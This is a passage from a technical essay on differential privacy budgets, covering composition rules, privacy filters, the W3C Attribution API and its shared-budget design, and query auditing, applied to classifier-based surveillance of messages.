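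Dwork and Roth call a δ of about one divided by the number of people "very dangerous", because a system could meet the definition of differential privacy and still publish a few people's complete records. One in a million is therefore too large for a database of a million people. Reducing δ to one in a billion raises the total in the example from 6.3 to 7.5.

Even at the lower figure of 6.3, the odds of a claim could rise by a factor of about 540, enough to turn a 1 percent suspicion into an 85 percent probability. Any one of the 100 queries alone could raise that suspicion only to 1.1 percent. These are worst cases, and typical answers would reveal less.

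### Stopping at a preset total

The advanced rule assumes that the number of queries and the ε of each are fixed beforehand. In practice, queriers may want to use a small ε for exploratory questions and a larger one for promising questions, or to keep asking until an answer exceeds some threshold. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) point out in *Privacy Odometers and Filters* that searching until a threshold is exceeded has no meaningful ε at the outset, because the search could go on indefinitely.

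A privacy filter is a rule that either lets the next query run or stops the process, based on the ε values so far, so that the total stays within a preset privacy budget. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (2026) describes the simplest filter, which uses basic composition and allows queries as long as the sum ε₁ + … + ε_t is no more than the budget.

Putting the ε values into the advanced formula as they come in does not always give a valid limit. A querier who sees the answers can choose the next ε in light of what has happened so far, or stop just when the noise happens to have been unusually revealing. Rogers and colleagues built a filter that avoids this problem, but with worse constants than the advanced rule. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, removed nearly all of that cost. In the version for queries without a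 δ of their own, their filter stops before

√(2 ln(1/δ) · Σε²) + ½Σε²

exceeds the budget, counting the query that is about to run. In the example of 100 queries at 0.1, the sum of the squares is 1, so the formula gives about 5.8. This is lower than 6.3 because Whitehouse and colleagues match a tighter version of the advanced rule.

More precise accounting can bring back the problem of adaptive queries. A variant called f-differential privacy replaces the single number ε with a curve. The curve describes how well an attacker could trade false positives against false negatives when guessing which of two databases is the real one. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) shows that the natural filter for these curves can fail when the querier chooses each query based on earlier answers.

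Rogers and colleagues also proposed privacy odometers, which show the loss so far without a preset budget. They prove that an odometer must sometimes report a higher loss than a filter would need to allow for. A filter is better suited to capping a profile, because an odometer doesn't stop the querier from learning more.

A filter's refusals reveal nothing new about the private messages, because they depend only on the ε values and the answers the querier has already seen.

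### Why an accurate flag breaks the budget

A flag about one person is useful only if it depends strongly on that person's data, and ε limits this dependence. Randomised response, the oldest method for adding noise to a yes/no answer, shows the problem. Survey researchers began using it in the 1960s to ask about embarrassing or illegal behaviour. In the version Dwork and Roth describe, the respondent tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the respondent tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails.

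Each respondent gives the true answer with probability 3/4, so a "yes" is three times as likely from somebody who did it as from somebody who didn't, which makes ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. Anyone who says "yes" can plausibly attribute the answer to the coin, and researchers can still estimate how common the behaviour is. A quarter of all respondents say "yes" by chance, and half of those who did it say "yes" truthfully, so if 40 percent of respondents say "yes", the true share is about 30 percent.

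With a biased coin, randomised response can give the true answer with any probability up to e^ε/(1 + e^ε). No ε-differentially private method can do better on a single yes/no question. Rogers and colleagues use a theorem by other researchers that, for any two neighbouring databases, processing the result of a randomised response can reproduce the output of any ε-differentially private algorithm.

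An answer that is right 99 percent of the time must be 99 times as likely when it is true as when it is false, so it uses ln 99, or about 4.6, of the privacy budget. Twenty such answers use about 92. The advanced rule gives an even larger total when each answer is this accurate. Matthew Green's three questions would use about 13.8 at this accuracy, which allows the odds of a claim to rise by a factor of almost a million.

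Suppose a regulator sets a total budget of 1 instead. Dividing it equally over 20 questions allows ε = 0.05 for each, and each answer is then right about 51 percent of the time. A system that receives all 20 questions together can coordinate the noise, but if the true answers are balanced and independent, even the best method gets only about 54 percent of them right. If the querier uses the whole budget on one question, the answer can be right 73 percent of the time.

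Rare traits pose another difficulty that the accuracy figure doesn't show. A search for fraud can tolerate few false alarms, because nearly everyone is innocent. If the system flags 1 percent of innocent people, it can flag at most 1.1 percent of fraudsters at ε = 0.1, and at most 2.7 percent even at ε = 1.

The limit also holds when the search covers a whole population. Bun, Steinke and Ullman note in *Make Up Your Mind* (2016) that, for reasonable privacy parameters, no differentially private algorithm can output a list of yes/no labels whose correlation with people's true labels is at least 1/2. If half the true labels and half the output labels are "yes", a correlation of 1/2 means that three quarters of all the labels are correct.

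Repeating a question can recover the accuracy lost to noise, but each new noisy answer uses more of the privacy budget. Bun and colleagues take a majority vote over many independently noisy lists to recover a list close to the truth. At ε = 0.05 per query, a querier would need to ask the same question about 8,700 times to reach 99 percent accuracy, but a filter with a budget of 1 would stop them after 20. A system can answer exact repetitions without using more of the budget by storing its first noisy answer and giving it again. But a differently worded prompt is a new query and needs new noise.

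Researchers generally do not offer differential privacy for answering questions about named people. Dwork and Roth write that nobody can answer such questions both accurately and safely. In *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, Vadhan (2017) gives the example of asking whether the saxophonist Sonny Rollins has a sensitive trait, and says that a system should not allow the question. A regulator could still permit a total budget of 92, but that would let the odds rise by a factor of about 10^40, so the limit would be less informative than a count of the 20 released bits.

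### Counts over many people

The same budget works well for questions about a large population. Suppose a classifier reads the messages of a million people and flags 3,000 people for signs of a new scam. To publish the count at ε = 0.1, the system adds noise that changes it by 10 people on average and by more than 30 only about 5 percent of the time. The noise doesn't increase with the population, so the relative error shrinks as the population grows.

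Under the basic rule, one hundred such counts sharing a total budget of 1 would each get ε = 0.01 and have an average error of 100 people. That error hardly matters to a public health agency that wants to know whether 3,000 or 6,000 people have a symptom. The noise hides whether any particular person was among them, up to the limit set by ε.

Some sets of counts use even less of the budget. Dwork and Roth consider publishing how many people in the 2010 US census had each of 10,000 first names. Each person adds to only one count, so the system doesn't need to divide the budget among the counts. At ε = 1, there is a 95 percent chance that all 10,000 published counts are within about 12 people of the true counts. The same applies to counts from a classifier that sorts each person into one of many categories, but not to counts from separate classifiers that may all flag the same person.

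Errors this small are possible only if people trust an operator to see the true labels and add the noise afterwards. If each phone randomises its own answer instead, the operator never sees the true labels, but the errors are much larger. At ε = 0.1, a count over a million phones would typically be wrong by about 10,000 people, which would hide 3,000 cases of a scam.

A system can also save budget if it knows the questions in advance. Bun and colleagues constructed a family of counting questions of which a system can answer exponentially more if it receives them all at once than if it must answer each before seeing the next. That family is somewhat contrived, but they prove a similar gap for ordinary threshold questions, such as how many people are below a given age, when δ must be zero. A system that accepts only a fixed list of approved questions may therefore give more accurate counts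 for the same ε.

AI companies face a version of this problem when they study how people use their chatbots. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, uses a language model to summarise conversations, groups similar ones and describes the groups to analysts. It tells the model to leave out identifying details, drops groups that are too small and checks the descriptions for private information. These precautions are sensible but don't provide an ε. Cohen and Nissim's result on k-anonymity is a reason not to treat a minimum group size alone as a guarantee.

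Urania, a system presented in 2025, tries to produce similar overviews with differential privacy. It adds noise when it groups conversations and when it selects keywords for each group, and a language model then writes descriptions from the keywords. This last step doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, whichever model is used, because it only post-processes outputs that are already private. Such a system could show that many people are asking for help with phishing emails, but it could not reliably identify any one of them, so a company that wants to suspend such a user's account needs another method.

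### Giving up protection for the people sought

A search cannot both find someone and hide them, so one solution is to stop trying to hide the people it is meant to find. In *Privacy for the Protected (Only)*, Kearns, Roth and colleagues (2015) divide the population into a protected group, such as ordinary citizens, and a targeted group, such as terrorists or people with a dangerous infection. The private data are each person's contacts. An agency can see all of these, but can learn which group a person belongs to only by investigating them through surveillance or a medical test.

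Their algorithm starts with a known target, investigates that person's contacts, then investigates the contacts of each new target until it has found a whole connected cluster. To find the next cluster, it scores everyone left by how close they are to known targets, for example by the number of shared contacts. It adds Laplace noise to the scores and investigates people in the resulting order. Finding k clusters uses (k − 1)ε of the privacy budget, however many people the agency investigates.

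Kearns and colleagues tested this with simulated targets on a network of 235,710 film actors and another of 956,043 scientific authors. They set ε to 0.05 for each new cluster. In the actor network, the noisy search found almost as many targets as an exact search when most targets belonged to one large cluster, but the gap was larger when the clusters were closer in size. The factor e^ε for protected people stayed below 2 in all three types of target group they tried, and was about 1.17 when one cluster dominated.

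The guarantee only limits what somebody who observes the agency's actions, such as a list of arrests, can infer about a protected person's contacts. The agency sees everything, and the targeted people have no guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't limit what the output reveals about which group a person belongs to.

This last exception matters most for classifier queries. Kearns and colleagues remark that an agency could investigate every person and publish all the targets with ε = 0, because it would not have used anyone's contacts. They reject this as too expensive and perhaps socially unacceptable. But a classifier that reads everyone's messages makes the investigation cheap. If its flag decides who is a target, flagging people would count as no privacy loss under the definition, and anyone flagged by mistake would lose their protection too.

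### Paying mainly for hits

Most searches return "no" far more often than "yes", and the sparse vector technique avoids most of the budget use that the "no" answers would otherwise cause. It applies to questions about whether a number exceeds a threshold, where one person's data can change the number only slightly, as with a count. In the standard version, the system adds noise to both the number and the threshold, and reports only whether the noisy number exceeds the noisy threshold. The total budget used is then roughly that of composing two queries for each "yes", however many times the answer was "no".

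For example, a platform could check every day in each of 1,000 towns whether more than 500 accounts show signs of a new scam. It might ask 365,000 such questions in a year and use privacy budget only for the few dozen that trigger alarms. Reporting how many accounts were involved in an alarm uses more of the budget.

*The Target-Charging Technique for Privacy Analysis across Interactive Computations* (2023) extends the idea to any test that is already differentially private. When ε is small, the system could have drawn most of its answers from a distribution that is the same for two neighbouring databases. The remaining answers do depend on the data, and each has a good chance of being a hit, so the number of hits indicates how often the system used the data. For small ε, each hit uses about as much of the privacy budget as two ordinary queries, plus a safety margin.

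A querier can also specify the answer it expects and use privacy budget mainly when the result differs. This suits a system that runs the same queries every day, since most of today's answers will probably match yesterday's. The method requires a δ above zero, and when only a few results differ, the safety margin cancels much of the saving.

The tighter bound on total disclosure applies only if each test satisfies ε-differential privacy. At ε = 0.1, a test that rarely flags the innocent also rarely flags the guilty, so the bound does not make a flag about one person accurate. It lets a long series of noisy tests fit within the privacy budget, and is most useful where the tests concern many people and one person's data hardly affect the result.

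### A separate account for each person

Ordinary accounting deducts the same amount from everyone's privacy budget, based on the most that anyone's data could have affected an answer. Feldman and Zrnic (2020), in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, instead base each person's deduction on how much their own data could have affected it. If a system counts the people a classifier flags, a person who isn't flagged adds nothing to the count and uses none of their budget. A flagged person uses part of theirs, and once too little remains, the system leaves them out of later counts.

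This allows a very long series of counts if each person appears in only a few. Feldman and Zrnic prove that the error grows with the square root of the number of times the system may count the same person, rather than the number of questions. A platform could count participants in thousands of activities this way, since most people take part in only a few.

The published counts are accurate only for people who still have budget left. Once many classifiers have flagged someone, later results leave that person out, so the counts become too low, although the privacy guarantee still holds. A person left out this way may be exactly the kind the querier wants to study, such as someone with signs of several types of fraud.

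The individual accounts also have to stay secret. Feldman and Zrnic point out that a person's loss figure depends on their sensitive data, so the figure alone does not guarantee privacy. If an agency could see that somebody had used up their budget after 20 questions about crime, it could infer that the classifiers had flagged that person repeatedly. And when a question concerns one named person, the whole privacy loss falls on that person, so keeping separate accounts does not reduce it.

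### Choosing the total

No calculation can decide how much disclosure people should accept. Vadhan suggests setting ε to a small constant, such as 0.1, for typical uses. Dwork and Roth think small values of ε offer similar protection, so exceeding a small limit by a factor of two need not cause alarm. They are more cautious about interpreting large values, because a system that fails to meet ε = 15 might have a meaningless flaw or might reveal the whole database.

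The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guidelines for evaluating differential privacy, SP 800-226, finalized in 2025, do not prescribe one value of ε for every use. They treat the unit of privacy as part of the guarantee, so ε = 1 for a single message is not comparable to ε = 1 for a person's whole history.

A regulator could set the budget by choosing a conclusion to prevent, such as the answers raising a 1 percent suspicion about someone above 5 percent. The odds may then rise by a factor of at most 5.2, which gives a total ε of about 1.65. If this budget is split evenly across 100 counts of a million people, the average error added to each count is about 61 people. Twenty yes/no answers about one person would each be about 52 percent accurate under the same total budget.

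The regulator must also decide how long the budget lasts. A budget of 1.65 that resets every month allows a total of 198 over ten years under the basic rule, if the questions keep drawing on the same messages. Separate budgets for several agencies add up in the same way if the agencies share their answers. If the agencies share a single budget instead, one of them can use up what the others need.

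## Keeping one privacy budget across many queriers

Separate budgets add up when queriers pool their answers. If ten agencies each have a budget of ε = 1 for the same person, the total is 10, and the odds of a claim about that person can rise by a factor of about 22,000, compared with 2.7 under one agency's budget. A single agency could reach the same total if it could register under ten names.

The closest working example comes from online advertising, where anyone can become a querier by setting up a website. In *Big Bird*, Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues (2026) study the Attribution API, a browser standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) is drafting. They prove that separate budgets can fail even if no queriers cooperate, and design a shared budget that fake websites can't easily exhaust.

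### How the browser answers advertisers

To tell advertisers which ads lead to sales, companies have long tracked people across sites with cookies and similar identifiers. The Attribution API would give advertisers noisy totals instead.

Suppose a news site shows somebody an ad for shoes and asks the browser to save a record of it, which stays on the device. When the person later buys the shoes, the shop asks the browser for a report. The browser looks for matching ads and writes an encrypted report crediting the purchase to one or more of them. The shop can't read the report. It collects reports from many customers and sends them to an aggregation service, which sums them, adds noise and returns a total for each group of ads. Under W3C's *Attribution Level 1* (2026), two organisations run this service jointly using secure multi-party computation, and individual reports stay secret as long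 as one of the two is honest.

The browser keeps a separate privacy budget for each shop and each week of saved ads. The accounting method comes from *Cookie Monster* (Tholoniat, Sodhi and colleagues, 2024). It reduces each device's budgets only for what that device's own data could contribute, much like the individual accounts described in the last section. If the person saw no relevant ad in a given week, the browser deducts nothing from that week's budget. If a shop requests a report at ε = 0.2 for a purchase worth 75, and has set the maximum at 150, the browser deducts at most 0.1 from each week that contains a relevant ad.

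Once a shop has used up its budget for a week, the browser leaves that week's ads out. If no ads remain, it sends an encrypted report containing only zeros, which looks like any other report, so the shop can't tell that the browser left ads out.

### When one querier's results change another's data

Earlier proofs that separate budgets work treated each querier in isolation or assumed that the data never change. But queriers act on what they learn, and their actions create new data. For example, a news site may show an ad for shoes or hats, depending on which shop bids more, and both shops base their bids on earlier results. The hat shop's future data then partly reflect what the shoe shop has learned.

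Tholoniat and colleagues prove that one querier's privacy loss can then exceed its budget by an amount proportional to the number of other queriers. Their proof constructs an extreme case. Suppose nine websites each ask whether a certain record exists, and each receives the true count, 0 or 1, with Laplace noise at ε = 1. Each gets a result above one half about 70 percent of the time if the record exists and about 30 percent if it doesn't. Suppose also that each result above one half adds one new record to the data that a tenth website can query.

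The tenth website requests the total number of records, also at ε = 1. Before noise, the total averages 7.3 if the original record exists and 2.7 if it doesn't. The noisy answer is 10 or more 7.4 percent of the time if the record exists and 0.1 percent of the time if it doesn't, a ratio of about 74. The website has stayed within its budget of 1, which should have limited this ratio to 2.7. An answer of 10 or more would raise the estimated probability that the record exists from 1 percent to 43 percent.

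In this example, the privacy loss is about 4.3, and each additional website would add about 0.37. The theorem shows only that such cases exist. Real markets pass on information much less neatly, and the proof doesn't measure how much they leak this way.

The same thing could happen with classifier queries. Suppose a tax agency's classifier flags a man and the agency sends him a letter. He messages his brother about it, and a welfare agency's classifier then reads the message for signs of financial trouble. The welfare agency uses up privacy budget only for its own question, but the answer partly reflects what the tax agency learned.

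### When queriers share a limit

The W3C had already planned a shared limit on top of the separate budgets, to defend against websites that pool their answers. Tholoniat and colleagues prove that a shared limit can break the guarantees of the separate budgets, even if the data never change.

A querier with its own filter learns nothing new from a refusal, but when queriers share a filter, a refusal also depends on what the others asked after seeing their own answers. Suppose many advertisers first ask for a rough count and ask for details only if that rough count is high. If the true count is high, more of them will ask for details, and the shared budget will run out sooner. A newcomer whose request is refused can infer that the true count is probably high.

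The Attribution API hides refusals, but when a device's shared budget runs out, its data disappear from the new querier's totals. The lower total can still reveal the same information as a refusal.

Separate budgets would be sound if each querier's data were completely unrelated to the others' and the shared limit never blocked any querier. Tholoniat and colleagues think these conditions almost certainly can't be met. They advise against loosening the shared limit to get closer to them, because that would weaken users' privacy.

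### One budget, and how to exhaust it

The proposed remedy is to make the shared budget the main privacy guarantee. Each device has one budget for each week of data, and every querier draws on it. This limits what all queriers learn together, including anything one learns from another's results or from a refusal. Pooling answers or inventing identities does not raise the limit.

But anyone who can send queries can now use up the shared budget. Suppose each site may use 1 unit of a shared budget of 8. A malicious site could redirect a visitor through eight fake shops, each of which uses its full allowance on fake ads. After that one visit, honest shops would get only zeros from that device that week, and if enough people visited the malicious site, the honest shops' totals would be far too low. The standard's editors had treated this attack as an obstacle to advancing the draft.

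A cap on requests would stop a crude attack, but it would also count the many honest requests that use no privacy budget because the person never saw a relevant ad. A cap loose enough to allow honest measurement would leave room for attackers. Limiting how much budget all sites can use in an hour would stop a sudden attack but not a slow one, and would hurt small advertisers that need their whole allowance at once. Limiting the budget used per click would still let a popular site use up the budget over many clicks by the same person.

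Big Bird relies on the fact that honest measurement involves at least two sites, one where a person sees an ad and another where they buy something. It has three limits:

- Each site that shows ads has a quota for how much of the shared budget anyone can spend on measuring its ads.
- Each shop has a quota for how much spending its purchases can trigger.
- After each deliberate action by the user, such as a click, only two or three sites can save ads or request reports.

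A request goes through only if the querier's own budget, the shared budget and the relevant quotas all have enough left. Otherwise the browser drops that week's data and deducts nothing. An attacker therefore wastes a request by including even one fake ad site with an exhausted quota. In the main tests, the shared budget was 8, ad sites had a quota of 2, shops had a quota of 1, and each click could involve two sites. To drain the shared budget, an attacker would need at least four fake ad sites, eight fake shops (one site can be both) and four clicks by the same person. Getting real people to click repeatedly is harder than setting up fake sites.

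### Results on advertising data

Tholoniat and colleagues tested Big Bird on 30 days of data from the advertising company Criteo, resampled to represent 1.4 million devices. They measured how far 526 advertisers' totals were from the true values, with and without simulated attacks from some of the busiest sites. One attacker chose among its 25 fake sites at random, while the other knew exactly how much of every quota was left on each device, which a real attacker probably wouldn't know.

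| Median error in honest advertisers' totals | No attack | Random attacker | All-knowing attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate budgets only | 5.2% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Shared budget without quotas | 5.2% | about 48% | about 48% |
| Shared budget with Big Bird's quotas | 5.2% | 5.5% | 28.6% |

Separate budgets prevent this attack because there is no shared budget to exhaust, but they don't limit the total disclosed. Allowing only one site per click reduced the error caused by the all-knowing attacker to 10 percent or less. With 100 fake sites, the random attacker raised the error only to 6.4 percent, and the all-knowing attacker gained nothing from having more than ten fake sites.

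The quotas need tuning. When each ad site had a quota of 0.5, honest advertisers had a median error of 14 percent even without an attack. With a quota of 5, the random attacker could raise the error to about 20 percent.

The privacy guarantee comes from a proof, and these tests measure only accuracy. The data came from a single advertising company, so they probably underestimate how many queriers would compete for a device's budget. The simulation also used daily budgets instead of the standard's weekly ones, because Criteo's device identifiers changed every day.

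The size of the shared budget is more troubling. Tholoniat and colleagues derived it from how much measurement advertisers need. In the Criteo data, a budget of 2 would cover a typical device, but covering the 85th percentile of activity would require 8, and the 99th would require 32. With a budget of 8, the odds that a claim about a person is true can rise by a factor of about 3,000.

### What the standard promises

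W3C published the first draft of *Privacy-Preserving Attribution* in April 2025. In July 2026, Digiday reported that the draft had entered wider review and that Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla had contributed to the group behind it. The September 2026 version, still a working draft, includes a shared budget and quotas for ad sites, and a single click can enable only one site to use the API. Two of the draft's editors also co-wrote the Big Bird paper.

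W3C now acknowledges both failures and says that the assumptions behind separate budgets cannot hold in practice. It still treats the separate budgets as the main protection and the shared budget as a fallback, arguing that a shared budget large enough for many sites is too large to provide meaningful protection by itself. Tholoniat and colleagues instead claim a privacy guarantee only for the shared budget and keep the separate ones so that the system stays useful. Both positions are reasonable, but neither guarantees users a small limit on disclosure.

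Any privacy budget also makes mistakes hard to correct. *What Happens When The Attribution Cartel Meets Advertising’s Halo Effect?* (2026), an opinion piece in AdExchanger, objects that an error in one report could permanently prevent a corrected report on the same data. An agency that ran the wrong version of a classifier would have the same problem, because it would already have seen the answers.

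### Budgets that renew

A weekly budget, like the monthly one in the last section, does not limit what queriers learn over a lifetime. With a weekly budget of ε = 1, the total can reach 52 over a year and 520 over ten years. The tighter composition rules help little. If δ is one in a billion, the formula by Whitehouse and colleagues gives about 72 for one year, which is worse than adding up the weeks, and about 407 for ten years, which is lower than 520 but still far too high to be a meaningful limit.

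The Attribution API ties each budget to the week when the browser saved the ad, not the week when a querier asks, and never refills it. A shared budget of 1 would therefore permanently limit what sites could learn about something that appeared in only one week's data, such as a single ad for a clinic. But a chronic illness or a religion may leave traces every week, and over a year, 52 separate budgets of 1 provide almost no protection for it.

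If queriers received a new budget for classifier queries each week, even a secret in a single old message would have no lifetime limit on disclosure, because they could ask about it again with each new budget. If each week's data had its own fixed budget instead, a classifier that read ten years of messages would have to draw on all 520 budgets. This is stricter, but the limit for anything that recurs every week would still be the sum of those budgets.

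To keep the total privacy loss for a year at 1, the system could allow only about 0.019 a week. A weekly count of flagged people would then have an average error of 52 people, which is acceptable for a count in the thousands. Keeping the total at 1 for eighty years would raise that error to about 4,200. Even under the yearly limit, a weekly yes/no answer about one person would be right barely more than half the time.

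W3C calls its choice of a one-week budget period largely arbitrary. With a longer period, the budget would renew less often, but sites would run out more often and then have to wait longer.

If a browser erased both its history and its record of how much privacy budget had been used, the budget would accidentally renew, and sites could query any remaining data again. To prevent this, when users delete their browsing history, the draft has the browser stop using ads from that week or earlier.

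### A ledger for each person

Monitoring by several agencies would also need a shared ledger for each person that counts every answer against one budget, whoever asked. AI systems make this more important because a company can run thousands of copies of an AI agent. If each copy had its own budget, the company could easily multiply its total budget by running more copies.

The browser standard doesn't give each person a single budget, because every browser keeps its own. A person who uses one browser on a phone and another on a laptop has two. A single budget would require someone to know that both browsers belong to the same person, and a list of everyone's devices and accounts would itself be a privacy risk.

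In Matthew Green's scenario, the phone could keep the ledger, as the browser does in the Attribution API. Agencies would not have to see each other's queries, but the ledger would not include queries on copies of the data held elsewhere, such as bank records or messages on a company's servers. A central office could count those too if every database had to report to it, but it would then know which agencies were interested in whom.

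Agencies may also refuse to share information about their queries. Dwork, Naor and Vadhan (2012), in *The Privacy of the Analyst and The Power of the State*, point out that law enforcement queries could alert criminals to an investigation. They also prove that servers answering statistical questions with differential privacy must share information about past queries to answer very many. Without sharing, the limit is roughly the square of the number of people in the database, while servers that coordinate can answer exponentially more questions.

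One proposed system hides each analyst's questions from the others, but its answers are less accurate. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the error for a database of a million people rises from about 0.1 percent to about 3 percent of the population.

The ledger can reveal a lot even if it contains no answers. An entry might show that a counter-terrorism unit asked about somebody last Tuesday. Under individual accounting, the balance alone can depend on what the classifiers found. W3C acknowledges that the browser's budget records contain information about people's browsing, and recommends that browsers let users view the status of their saved ads and past reports. If a phone similarly showed its owner every query, the owner could challenge improper surveillance, but a suspect could also learn of an investigation.

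A simple ledger could store only the total ε used on each person, because basic composition needs nothing else. A stolen ledger would then reveal less, as long as the ε for each query was fixed in advance, regardless of the answer. Auditors would still need a fuller record to check that these amounts were correct.

A government has an advantage over a browser because it knows how many agencies will share the budget. It could give each of ten agencies a permanent share of 0.1 from a total budget of 1. No agency could use up another's share, and refusals would not reveal what other agencies had asked. Although one agency's results could still affect another's data, the total would stay at 1. But an agency with an urgent question could not use budget that others had left unused.

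Other parts of Big Bird are much less useful for monitoring. The Attribution API combines reports from many people before anyone sees a result, so its noise can hide individuals without ruining the totals. An agency that wants to know whether one particular person is committing fraud can't combine that person's data with other people's. A yes/no answer that is right 99 percent of the time uses about 4.6 units of privacy budget, so even a shared budget of 8 units would allow only one such answer per budget period.

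Big Bird's quotas also work because advertisers measure things people do, such as clicking and buying. An agency can run a classifier on someone's messages every night without the person doing anything. A court order or a registered case could replace the click, with a limit on how many queries each one permits. Someone independent of the agencies would need to issue the orders and register the cases, because an agency that could open its own cases could open as many as it wanted.

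## Auditing each query against what has already been answered

A privacy budget protects people by adding noise, and enough noise to hide one person makes a yes/no answer about that person nearly useless. Query auditing instead keeps answers exact and refuses any question whose answer, combined with all the earlier ones, would reveal too much.

An auditor can keep a set of all the records a person could have, given the answers so far. The set starts with every possible record, and each answer removes the records that would have produced a different answer. When a new question arrives, the auditor calculates how many records would remain after a yes and how many after a no, and refuses to answer if either number is too small.

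*Anosy* (Guria, Vazou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that works this way. In its example, an app shows restaurant ads to people near a branch. A person is somewhere on a grid of about 400 by 400 points, or roughly 160,000 in total, and the restaurant chain may ask whether the person is within 100 units of a branch. The system measures distance by adding the horizontal and vertical distances, as if the person had to walk along city blocks, so the points within 100 units of a branch form a diamond.

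A yes for a branch at (200, 200) leaves 20,201 points where the person could be. A yes for a branch at (400, 200), on the edge of the grid, would by itself leave 10,201. But the two diamonds touch at a single point, so anyone who gets a yes to both questions must be at (300, 200). Two one-bit answers have then reduced 160,000 possibilities to one. (The researchers who located dating-app users relied on the same kind of question.)

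If at least 100 points must remain, the system answers the question about (200, 200). If that answer is yes, it refuses the question about (400, 200). It would still answer a question about a branch at (300, 200), because another yes would leave 5,101 points and a no would leave 15,100.

No auditor can compute such sets exactly for every possible question, so Anosy uses rectangles that fit inside them. After the yes for (200, 200), it keeps a rectangle of 6,837 points, about a third of the diamond. The true set is at least as large as the rectangle, so Anosy never lets the number of possibilities fall below 100, but it refuses some safe questions. Several rectangles together can fit the diamond more closely than one.

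Guria and colleagues tested how many questions the rule would allow. They placed a person at a random point, asked about up to 50 randomly placed restaurants, and stopped at the first refusal. They did this 20 times for each level of precision. With one rectangle for each possible answer, every run got at least three answers, but only two runs got a sixth, and the longest got seven. With ten rectangles, the longest run got 14. The rule was the same, so the extra answers came only from a better approximation. A system that refused one question and went on to the next might have answered more.

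### When a refusal gives the answer away

The auditor should refuse the question about (400, 200) to everyone who got a yes for (200, 200), because refusing selectively would reveal a location. Such a person could be at any of 20,201 points, and only (300, 200) would produce a yes. A no would do no harm, because it would leave 20,200 possibilities. But if the auditor looked up the person's location and refused only when the person was at (300, 200), a refusal would reveal the location as precisely as a yes to anyone who knew how the auditor made its decisions.

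*Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides by Shmatikov, gives an example from the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. Three people each have a secret number, and the querier knows that the numbers add up to 15. The querier asks for the largest. If it is 7, the answer doesn't reveal anyone's number, because the querier can't tell whose it is. If it is 5, all three numbers must be 5. An auditor that checks the true numbers and refuses only harmful answers would therefore refuse only when all three are 5, so the querier could infer all three numbers from the refusal.

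A refusal can also reveal more once a later query is answered. In another of Nissim's examples, each number lies between 0 and 100, and the auditor won't let anybody learn one almost exactly. If it refuses to give the sum of two numbers, both must be close to 0 or both close to 100. Suppose the querier then learns that one of them and a third number add up to 50. That rules out the high values, so from one refusal and one answer the querier knows that the first two numbers are close to 0 and the third is close to 50.

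In the Stanford doctoral thesis *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy*, Kenthapadi writes that earlier research had overlooked this problem. An attacker could use some of the previously proposed auditors to learn private values of a large fraction of the people in a database.

Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Nissim proposed a solution in 2005 called simulatable auditing. The auditor may decide whether to answer using only the past questions, the past answers and the new question. The querier knows all of these and could run the same calculation, so a refusal reveals nothing new. Anosy follows this principle by checking which locations would still be possible after either answer, without looking at the person's actual location.

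The auditor must refuse many questions that would have been harmless for the person concerned. In Nissim's first example, it can never give the largest number once the querier knows the total, because the three numbers might be equal. In the restaurant example, it refuses a question that would have been safe at all but one of 20,201 points. The order of the questions also matters, because each answer narrows the possibilities and can block later questions that would have been more useful to the querier.

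With yes/no attributes, a strict version of the rule can block almost every query. Suppose a querier asks how many of 50 people a classifier has flagged. A count of 0 or 50 would reveal whether each person was flagged, so an auditor that had to rule out any chance of this would refuse even this first question. Yet such a count may be extremely unlikely. If half of the population has the trait and the 50 people are a random sample, the chance that all or none of them have it is about one in 560 trillion.

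Kenthapadi therefore also offers a probabilistic definition, under which an auditor can answer a query when a serious disclosure is possible but unlikely enough. This makes auditing more useful, but the auditor has to estimate how likely different records are. For traits that classifiers look for, such as fraud or a rare illness, that estimate has to be good where data are scarcest.

*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* instead describes an auditor that works out everything a refusal reveals and considers this, along with past answers, when deciding whether to answer the next question. That would prevent attacks like the one in Nissim's second example, in which a later answer and an earlier refusal together reveal the secret. But it can't protect a secret that the refusal alone gives away. The person at (300, 200) is safe only if the auditor also refuses the question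 for people at enough other points.

### How hard the calculation is

An auditor can understand every question and still struggle to see what the answers imply together. Shmatikov gives an example with equations, which could describe published counts of flagged people. Exactly one of Ann, Ben and Cara is flagged, exactly one of Ben and Dan is, and exactly one of Ann and Dan is. Each count covers at least two people, but together they reveal everyone's status. Ann and Ben must both differ from Dan, so they have the same status. They can't both be flagged, because only one of Ann, Ben and Cara is. So neither is flagged, and Cara and Dan are.

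With four people, this is easy to work out. Jon Kleinberg, Christos Papadimitriou and Prabhakar Raghavan proved that the general problem of deciding whether a set of such counts determines anyone's yes/no value is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Jonsson and Krokhin (2008), in *Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases*, extended the result to other types of question. They worked out which types allow efficient auditing, and showed that all others are coNP-complete if a certain conjecture is true. (Andrei Bulatov and Dmitriy Zhuk independently proved the conjecture in 2017.)

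They also studied whether answers narrow a value down without determining it. Suppose an attribute can be low, medium or high. For some types of question, an auditor can efficiently check whether the answers determine somebody's value exactly, but checking whether they leave at most two possibilities is coNP-complete. So an auditor may be able to enforce a weak rule quickly but have no fast way to enforce a stronger one.

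Shmatikov describes one shortcut, by Kleinberg and colleagues, that looks for pairs of people who appear in exactly the same counts and have opposite values. Swapping their values would leave every published count unchanged, so the counts can't reveal either person's value. If everybody belongs to such a pair, the answers are safe. The check is quick and errs on the side of refusing, but it uses people's true values, so its refusals can leak information about them.

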